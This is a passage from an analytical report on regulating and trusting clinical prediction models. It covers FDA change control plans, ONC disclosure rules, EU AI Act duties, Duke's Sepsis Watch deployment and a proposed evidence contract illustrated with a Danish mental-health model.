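Clearance applies to the product as it was when the FDA examined it, but developers often want to retrain a model. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise certain future changes in advance. Kelly describes its three parts:

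- The *description of modifications* lists what the maker may change.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will test each change, including the data, the performance measures, the statistical tests and the results needed to pass.
- The *impact assessment* considers the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose the plan for a sepsis alert allows yearly retraining, but its protocol permits an update only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 55%. The new version finds 60% of the sepsis cases in its test. With 500 sepsis cases in the test, the interval runs from about 56% to 64%, and the update passes. With only 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%, and the update fails. Because the protocol sets the threshold in advance, the maker can't decide after the test that 60% is good enough.

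The protocol's value depends on the measure it uses. If it counted late alerts as successes, as early tests of Epic's model did, an update could pass every year without giving anyone a useful warning. Kelly adds that the protocol can specify the events that should prompt retraining, such as a shift in the data. The plan cannot extend the device beyond its authorised use, so a maker that wanted to offer an adult sepsis alert for children might need a new submission.

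### Source attributes in record systems

A second American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), instead made suppliers disclose what they knew. ONC certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under a rule that took effect in 2024, certified systems had to give users access to *source attributes*, a standard set of facts about each predictive tool that the supplier provided.

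ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 such items, covering the tool's purpose and intended patients, when not to use it, the make-up of its training data, its fairness and validity, and how the supplier monitors and updates it. The supplier also had to analyse the tool's risks under eight headings, including "intelligibility". Most of the others, such as validity, reliability and safety, concerned how the tool behaved.

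The rule required suppliers to disclose tests but not to carry them out. For 11 of the 31 items, which covered external validation, effects on patients' outcomes, performance on local data and the schedule for updates, the system could list the information as unavailable. The only performance results suppliers had to provide were from test data with the same source as the training data. The Toronto kidney model did well on such data before it failed its silent trial.

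A blank entry could still have shown a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model in 2018 that nobody had recorded an external test. The list also required a description of what the tool's output meant, which might have led someone to ask how Epic defined sepsis. But the list might not have revealed that the model used antibiotic orders, because suppliers had to say whether they used inputs such as race, age and sex but didn't have to list every other input.

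ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to tell their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!", but few seem to have done so. On October 28, 2026, ONC published a final rule that removes the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), which also reports that ONC relied on developers' accounts of low engagement among clinical users. When ONC proposed the removal, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

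Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the disclosures were worthless. A ward doctor has little reason to read 31 items about a tool her hospital has already installed. The people who choose the tool have more reason to read them, and one careful reader could protect thousands of patients. The reports of how much customers used the information came from the developers, who also bore the cost of providing it.

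According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital can write the same list into its contract with a supplier, though a large health system can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

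### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that device law requires an independent organisation (a *notified body*) to assess. A maker can't avoid these duties by showing doctors the basis of a recommendation.

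Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer of a medical tool is typically a hospital or clinic. A doctor can interpret a 40% risk of sepsis if she knows from calibration data that about 40 in 100 patients given that score developed it. The requirement therefore does not necessarily demand intrinsic trust, though its wording suggests it. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known limits, but they must describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". An opaque model therefore seems able to comply without explaining each result.

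Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because a doctor who knows that she might trust an alert too much may still not know which alert is wrong.

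Article 15 concerns extrinsic trust. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, along with robustness and protection against cyberattack. Kelly explains that makers must declare their accuracy metrics and test or validate them. The Article sets no minimum sensitivity or AUC, since a suitable figure for a sepsis alert might be unsuitable for cancer screening. Other Articles require representative data and monitoring during use. Monitoring could reveal a fault that no individual overseer noticed, such as a gradual fall in accuracy among older patients.

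Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. More importantly, it covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. Annex III does include systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency, so a patient may have the right there.

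### Postponement and a possible exit for devices

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Makers of medical AI must already comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence.

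The duties may change again before they take effect. Manufacturers already face assessment under device law and complain that the AI Act would make them repeat much of the same work. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements for AI devices. Under the committee's negotiating position, which is not law, the European Commission would instead write rules specifically for these devices, and hospitals would have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk ones.

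In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, had warned against taking devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in assessments, and manufacturers have one in avoiding them. Removing duplicated paperwork would do patients little harm. The effect of a wider change would depend on whether the new rules kept the requirements on oversight and declared accuracy, and nobody can judge that until the Commission writes those rules.

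### One sepsis tool under both systems

The ward doctor's sepsis score predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within a day, using laboratory results and vital signs that nurses record on their rounds. In the United States, it could meet the first criterion of the Cures Act, but not if it also used the continuous trace from a heart monitor. It meets the second criterion because its inputs are ordinary clinical facts. Under the third, it would depend on the FDA's discretion because it gives a single result.

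The score fails the fourth criterion because the decision is urgent. CITI Program likewise reads the current guidance as treating time-critical stroke and sepsis alerts as devices. The score would be a device even if a doctor could add it up on paper from a short points table. Its maker would need to satisfy the FDA with evidence of its performance, and could propose a change control plan for retraining it.

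Suppose the maker also sells a version that uses the same kind of model and data to predict which patients will develop sepsis in the year after they leave hospital. A doctor has time to review the basis of that prediction, so this version might escape active enforcement without anyone outside the company testing it. The hospital would also be slower to notice this version's failures, because some patients it missed would fall ill at home or go to another hospital.

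In the EU, both versions would probably be medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, which would make them high-risk. From August 2028, unless the law changes, the maker would have to declare the score's accuracy, explain how to interpret it, and design it so that doctors could disregard an alert and the hospital could switch the score off. A readable points table would make it easier to meet the duties on interpretation and oversight, but the maker would still have to declare the accuracy of a table derived by machine learning.

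Neither set of rules guarantees that the maker's test fits the hospital's purpose. An American reviewer or a European notified body could have accepted the AUC that Epic reported for its first model without asking how the company had defined sepsis and decided when it began.

Suppose a European patient gets a low score, waits too long for treatment and asks for an explanation. If she was on a ward, Article 86 gives her no right to one. If an emergency department used the tool to decide whom to see first, she may have a right to an explanation from the hospital. The hospital might tell her that her score was 8%, that staff gave priority to patients above 14%, and that a nurse followed the score. That would explain why she waited, but the hospital could say all of it without knowing why the model produced 8%.

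## How health systems decide what to deploy

A regulator may accept a maker's test of a model without asking whether the model fits a particular hospital's needs, so the hospital has to find that out for itself. Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, did this for the deep-learning model in Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University Hospital's emergency department began using in November 2018. The model gives no reasons for its scores. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains why the team that built Sepsis Watch thought staff could trust the model without explanations. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps from proposal to launch. Both accounts come from that team, so they are well informed but not independent.

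### The problem Duke chose

An earlier automatic alert at Duke had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patients did no better. In 2015 a group of frontline clinicians proposed trying again. They thought most failures in treating sepsis happened after someone had noticed it, when staff started the treatment but didn't finish it.

American hospitals have to report how often they complete a set of steps for septic patients within three and six hours. Sendak and colleagues give one hospital's figures for the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in its emergency department between March and August 2018. Within three hours, 90% of them had a blood culture, 77% had a lactate test and 62% had antibiotics, but only 51% had all three. A more accurate alarm would have done little for a patient whose doctor already suspected sepsis but forgot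 the lactate test. The team that built the hospital's Sepsis Watch system therefore designed most of it to track treatment, and used the model for the smaller task of finding patients early.

The model also had little time to give a warning, because half of these patients met the criteria for sepsis within about two hours of arriving.

The team first looked for an existing model. In 2016 most sepsis models used data from intensive care, and the team found none validated for adults arriving at an emergency department, so they decided to build one from Duke's records.

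### Why the team did without explanations

The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order. Every hour it uses each patient's history, vital signs, test results and treatments to estimate how likely the patient is to meet the sepsis criteria within the next four hours. Clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability for it.

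Sendak and colleagues give several reasons for that choice. Hospitals treat sepsis in much the same way whatever caused it, so knowing why a score is high would seldom change the treatment. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing how the laboratory produces the results. And specialists disagree about what sepsis is. When experts from across the United States reviewed the same cases, they often disagreed about which patients had it. The profession therefore had no settled view of good reasoning, which Jacovi's intrinsic trust requires a model to match.

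The argument from standard treatment applies only once a doctor knows that the patient has sepsis, and she must first decide whether the alarm is right. One emergency physician at Duke complained of false alarms for patients whose chronic lung disease had flared up. A doctor who knew that fast breathing had raised the score might dismiss such an alarm sooner, although clinicians in experiments have often failed to use explanations this way.

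### Testing the model at Duke

The developers tested the model on a random fifth of their original records, from 2014 and 2015, and got an AUC of 0.88. On emergency visits from March to August 2018, its AUC was 0.94. The later test covered a different group of patients, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model had improved. In comparisons on past data, the model detected more cases early than the clinical scores and the other machine-learning methods the team tried.

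The team then ran a three-month silent trial, which it used to correct for changes in the format of the live data and to choose the score that would count as high risk. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after 72 hours, when they could see more of what had happened to each patient. They were to contact a patient's doctors if they saw that the patient needed immediate help.

The team chose the threshold based on staffing as well as accuracy. They wanted no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, which they thought one nurse could handle. They chose a score of 60%, at which the positive predictive value was 20%. The model rated about seven patients as high risk on an average day during the silent trial, so one or two of those ratings would have been correct.

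Those figures also show that the score was not a calibrated probability. If it had been, at least 60% of the patients above the threshold would have developed sepsis, but only 20% did. The miscalibration did limited harm because nurses saw a coloured card instead of a percentage. A hospital that displayed the raw score would have overstated the risk to its doctors at least threefold.

The team also deployed a slightly different version from the one it had compared with other methods. To save engineering work, it left out a component that modelled how each measurement changed between readings, and it reported that performance hardly fell. Anyone who uses the earlier comparisons to judge the live version is also relying on that report.

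A more serious question is whether the model learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis, since its inputs included antibiotics and lactate tests. Epic's first sepsis model also used doctors' orders, and at Michigan it was useless before doctors had placed any. Sendak and colleagues say that including such inputs improved performance, as it would if the model had learned to detect suspicion. The AUC of 0.94 doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from this. Counting only the scores before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did at Michigan, would measure it.

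### The model facts label

The team summarised the model for staff on a single page called "Model Facts", based partly on medicine labels. The page listed the model's purpose, its AUC on the two sets of past records and its proper uses. The team warned staff not to use the model in intensive care, where nobody had tested it, or treat a high score as a diagnosis. They also told other hospitals to test the model on their own patients first, and users to stop using it if performance declined or clinical staff raised concerns.

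The label stated plainly that the model was not interpretable and that it gave no rationale for its scores. This warning could prevent the false sense of understanding that a plausible explanation gives. The entry for performance on live patients was "TBD" (to be determined). An AUC of 0.94 sounds much more reassuring than a positive predictive value of 20%, but a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a doctor would learn more from the predictive value.

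### The nurses who relayed the alerts

The emergency physicians never saw the model's output directly. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which helps patients who suddenly get worse, monitored all the emergency patients on a tablet. A black card meant the patient already met the sepsis criteria, and a red card meant the model rated the patient as high risk. The nurse phoned the physician about every black or red card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse followed the case until staff had completed each step. The Sepsis Watch team worked with regulatory officials to have the system classified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device, though the FDA's current guidance treats urgent sepsis alerts as devices.

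The neural network produced only the red cards. The black cards came from simple criteria, which about 14 patients a day met in the silent trial, twice as many as the network rated as high risk. Most of the phone calls may therefore have been prompted by the simple criteria rather than the network.

Nurses soon began reading the patient's record before they called the physician, though nobody had designed this step. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. One nurse described opening a call by mentioning the patient's cough, the lactate test and the antibiotics, to show that she had studied the case. Physicians sometimes asked why the patient was high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. One said she knew only which colour the computer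 had given the patient.

The nurse was giving reasons to suspect sepsis in this patient, which are different from the reasons for the score. Her reasons can't misrepresent the model as long as she presents them as facts from the record. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work, which nurses did at Duke.

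Some nurses felt uneasy calling physicians about a patient whose record was nearly empty, so they waited for more results, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning. Physicians found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new from them. After the interviews, the team stopped requiring a call if the physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

### How clinicians came to rely on Sepsis Watch

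The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. They told Sandhu and colleagues that their trust had grown as they watched its predictions come true. They had also received data on the programme's results. One nurse noticed that patients arriving in her cardiac unit from the emergency department had already appeared on Sepsis Watch. This is some evidence that the model catches serious cases, but she didn't see the flagged patients who turned out to be well and never reached her unit.

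The physicians had seen more of its mistakes. One recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a call came about an hour later, and he concluded that the algorithm gave cultures too much weight. He noticed this without any explanation from the software, and Kamran and colleagues measured the same pattern in Epic's model. His account was only one doctor's impression, but the team could have checked it by comparing the times of orders and scores.

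Some physicians wanted to know how the model reached its predictions. Several also asked for feedback on patients they had missed and the model had caught. That feedback would have been extrinsic evidence, but selective, since a list of the model's successes would make even a poor model look useful. A fair report would also include false alarms and the patients the physicians caught but the model missed.

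The interviews can't show how common these views were, because they included only 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped develop Sepsis Watch. Three of those four were nurses, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

The team had worked to win staff over. Respected clinicians promoted Sepsis Watch to their colleagues as a home-grown solution, and the team never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. It showed managers statistics and showed clinicians individual cases, including failures. A colleague's enthusiasm or a well-chosen name would have helped a worse model just as much, but showing clinicians the failures helps make their trust warranted, because a worse model would have had more failures.

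Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that even when they doubted an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

### Whether patients benefited

The team's 2020 report on the launch has no data on whether patients did better. The team planned to assess this by comparing periods before and after the launch. The main outcome was how often staff completed the treatment steps, and the secondary outcomes were deaths, intensive care and length of stay. The team considered randomisation, but worried that the small group of trained nurses would also apply what they had learned to the control patients. According to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the study enrolled 32,003 people and ended on July 5, 2019.

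Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019, before that date, as it had planned to do if a pilot went well. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the pilot had finished in May and that a Duke manager had presented preliminary results on the treatment steps. Completing those steps is a reasonable early goal, but it doesn't prove that more patients survived.

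The literature has since overstated this evidence. A review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says that Sepsis Watch improved the completion of treatment steps and cites rates of 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures, but those are Duke's figures from before the launch.

Even a clear improvement after the launch would be hard to interpret, because staff had also just received training on sepsis and nurses had begun following up on unfinished steps. The alerts could also change who counts as septic. Before the launch, 122 of the 1,377 patients with sepsis died, or 8.9%. Suppose the alerts led doctors to test 200 more patients with mild illness, who then met the criteria for sepsis, and four of them died. The death rate would fall to 126 in 1,577, or 8.0%, even though the alerts had saved nobody.

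Sendak and colleagues suggest a trial that randomly assigns whole hospitals as a next step. This would avoid these problems, but it would still test the model, the nurses and the checklist together. To find out what the model adds, researchers could give every hospital the nurses and the checklist but give only some hospitals the red cards.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* evaluated another model, also by comparing periods before and after its launch, and the results are encouraging. Completion of the treatment steps rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths fell by 1.9 points. Nurses received those alerts too, and passed on about 55% of them to doctors. Patients whose alerts they passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time, but the nurses may have picked the patients who were most obviously ill.

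### What monitoring could find

A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to oversee Sepsis Watch, and a separate safety board included outside researchers and the chief nursing officer. The clinical team had set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. Few hospitals could have relied on so much evidence and oversight before 2020, but the weekly reports did not show when physicians wrongly dismissed alerts. They gave the number of patients on each list and how often staff completed the steps for patients on the treatment list. Patients reached that list only after a physician had agreed to treat them for sepsis, so the completion figure excluded anyone whose alert was wrongly dismissed, and the report looked no worse.

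The team checked the average values of the model's inputs and outputs daily and weekly, which could reveal a broken data feed. To look for bias, it brought in two social science institutes to interview and observe staff. These studies could show whether the system had changed people's roles or caused friction, but not whether the model missed cases more often among Black patients, who made up 40% of the emergency department's adults. That would require measuring the model's sensitivity for each racial group.

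All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting the students who helped. A small hospital can't do the same, but it can test a model someone else has built if it has past records and an analyst. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes such a test of Sepsis Watch, using 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system.

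### Kelly's evidence contract

Duke's team decided for itself what evidence to collect, whereas Kelly proposes a standard package that any health system could demand. The package is a contract that sets out professional duties but does not affect legal liability. The developer makes three promises about the model and supplies the evidence for them. The health system's governance body and its clinical safety officer verify that evidence every year, and again whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. Clinicians then rely on the model under the agreed conditions.

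| Promise | Evidence | Breach | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: predicted probabilities match what happens | AUC, sensitivity and similar measures; calibration error; a diagram of predicted against observed risk | Performance or calibration departs materially from its level at deployment | Recalibrate or retrain, find the cause, or suspend the model |
| Scope and equity: the model states whom it is for and works equally well across groups | The same measures and calibration plots for each group | A group's results depart materially from their level at deployment | Analyse the group, recalibrate, exclude the group from the stated use, or suspend |
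| Shift and uncertainty: the model signals when a patient is unlike those it learned from | Measures of uncertainty; how often the model declines to answer | Uncertainty departs materially from its level at deployment | Retrain on new data, verify again, revise the stated use, or suspend |

The developer must also supply a *model card*. Much like Duke's label, it lists the intended patients, the inputs and the assumptions about how staff will use the model. None of the three promises requires an explanation of the model's outputs.

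The contract's main advantage is settling in advance who must act when the model's performance falls. Duke had an informal rule, in one team member's words, "You build it, you own it". That works when the developers have an office in the hospital, but a hospital that buys a model needs that responsibility in writing.

### The contract at a Danish clinic

Kelly illustrates the contract with PrISM, a prototype for Internetpsykiatrien, Denmark's public online mental health service. People refer themselves for online therapy. PrISM uses their questionnaires and demographic details to estimate the probability that each of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia) is the right one. It is meant to help the psychologist who screens the referral before interviewing the patient. The evidence comes from the records of 1,068 past patients.

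As a measure of reliability, Kelly reports a *static calibration error* of 4.10%. This measure extends the expected calibration error to models with several possible answers by averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies across the answers. An average of about 4 points can include a large error for one treatment. If the gap were 1 point for three of the treatments and 13.4 points for the fourth, the average would still be 4.1, so a psychologist would want the figure for each treatment.

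PrISM's stated use is screening adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety. For equity, deployment would depend on results for each sex and each type of problem staying within a set margin of the overall result. With 1,068 patients and four treatments, some of these groups would be small, and Kelly acknowledges that small groups can make it impossible to analyze combinations of characteristics.

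To handle uncertainty and detect shift, the system would pass a case to a clinician instead of making a prediction when its uncertainty was higher than for 95% of the patients in the validation data. If new patients resembled the old ones, it would pass on about 5% of cases, or 10 in 200 referrals. If it passed on 24 in 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the service would have reason to look for a change in its patients or questionnaires, even before it knew whether any prediction was right.

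### A measure that needs the answer

The measure of uncertainty in Kelly's example can't do this job. He says that when a patient's data contain errors or look unfamiliar, the *negative log-likelihood* rises and the system may decline to answer. But Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, define this quantity by the probability the model gave to the correct answer:

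negative log-likelihood = −ln(p of the correct answer)

Nobody knows the correct answer for a new patient, so nobody can calculate it. *Predictive entropy*, which Kelly lists elsewhere in the contract, needs only the model's own probabilities:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose PrISM gives one patient a 90% probability for depression, 5% for social phobia, 3% for panic disorder and 2% for specific phobia. The entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, is 0.43 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers. For another patient, the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the entropy is 1.28. The system can send this second patient to a clinician at once. If the first patient turns out to have social phobia, the negative log-likelihood will be 3.0, compared with 0.1 if depression was correct. The higher score reveals a confident mistake, but it can't be calculated until someone has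 made the right diagnosis.

The service can use entropy to decide which new patients need a clinician, and negative log-likelihood to audit the model's predictions for past patients. Neither would flag the first patient in time, because the model was confident in a wrong prediction.

Kelly also shows that when he added errors to the data, PrISM's negative log-likelihood rose while its accuracy stayed about the same. He takes this as a sign that the model became suitably less confident. That may be right, but negative log-likelihood also rises when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, the opposite of what was promised. Plotting the entropy as well would show whether the model became less confident or more.

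### What a bad model could pass

Under Kelly's contract, a breach is a departure from the model's performance at deployment, and local staff decide how large a departure matters. A model that was poor at installation could therefore remain poor for years without a breach. The hospital also needs a minimum standard, but Kelly notes that the field has no accepted thresholds for many of these measures.

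He suggests that a hospital might define a breach as a statistically significant change. Whether a change counted as a breach would then depend heavily on the hospital's size. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 80% at deployment. In a clinic with 40 cases a year, a fall to 70% would not be significant at the usual 5% level, so the clinic would miss a serious decline. A large system with 10,000 cases would find even a fall to 79% significant and would investigate a trivial change. A hospital would do better to decide first how large a fall would harm patients, and then work out how many cases it needs to detect a fall of that size.

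Another weak point is that developers can exclude a group from the stated use. If a model works badly for patients over 80, the developer can meet its promised performance again by revising the model card to exclude them. This is honest and may be safer, but those patients then get nothing from the model.

Some dangerous models would meet all three promises. The invented pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective was perfectly calibrated, even for the asthmatic patients it put in danger, and its patients were just like those in its training data. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model with a related fault. It gave sicker Black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients because it predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it, and the health system spent less on Black patients. The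 model's calibration plot for each group could look excellent if it compared predicted with actual costs.

The contract doesn't require anyone to justify the choice of outcome that the model predicts, to count only alerts that come before the doctor suspects a problem, or to show that decisions improve. Hospitals could add these requirements without changing the contract's structure. Justifying the outcome would take little work, since it needs only a clear account of what the developers counted as a correct answer.

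PrISM is also an easy test for the contract because it is an interpretable model. Psychologists can see which questionnaire answers counted for and against each treatment, so if they came to rely on it, nobody could tell how much the contract's evidence had contributed. Kelly's evidence also comes from past records, so the example shows how to calculate the measures but not whether monitoring them would have protected anyone. Sepsis Watch would be a harder test, because its scores would fail the reliability promise as they stood. About 20% of patients with scores above 60% developed sepsis, yet nurses used it every day with some apparent success.

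### Whether explanations win clinicians over

Kelly's view of adoption is that "explainability fosters engagement, but validation governs deployment". Interviews at the Danish clinic support the claim about engagement. Kelly and his co-authors watched psychologists use PrISM on made-up patient records and asked what affected their trust. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the output, then considered the risks, then decided when they would rely on it. Explanations helped them, particularly ones that resembled the questionnaire scores they already used, and so did plots of the model's uncertainty. They would accept PrISM for screening before an interview, with a safeguard for patients at risk of suicide, and they wanted continuing data on its performance.

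In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) report similar views from 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina. The staff wanted to know why a patient was at risk and what they could do about it, and said their trust would develop over time. They also thought patients' social circumstances were central to judging risk.

In both studies, people responded to a design. The HIV clinicians saw three fixed examples with risk levels that the researchers had filled in, without a running model. The psychologists had no real patients and no record of successes and failures. Their answers show what makes clinicians willing to try a system, but the participants would have trusted a model that performed badly just as much.

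Duke's Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can get clinicians to use a model without explanations. The nurses helped design it, watched it work and received regular results, and they used it throughout the pilot. Explanations might have won over more of the physicians, some of whom asked for them. But the physicians also disliked the interruptions and the late calls, and an explanation that cited a blood culture they had just ordered would have done little to persuade them. Sagona and colleagues argue that clinicians lose trust in both the tool and the institution when managers leave them out of the choice. Their argument fits Duke's experience at least as well as one based on the lack of explanations.

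Kelly's claim about deployment works better as advice than as a description of what health systems do. Duke required local tests and a silent trial before launch, but it expanded the system before the main study had ended. Health systems seem to have deployed Epic's first model mainly because it was convenient, and independent validation came later.
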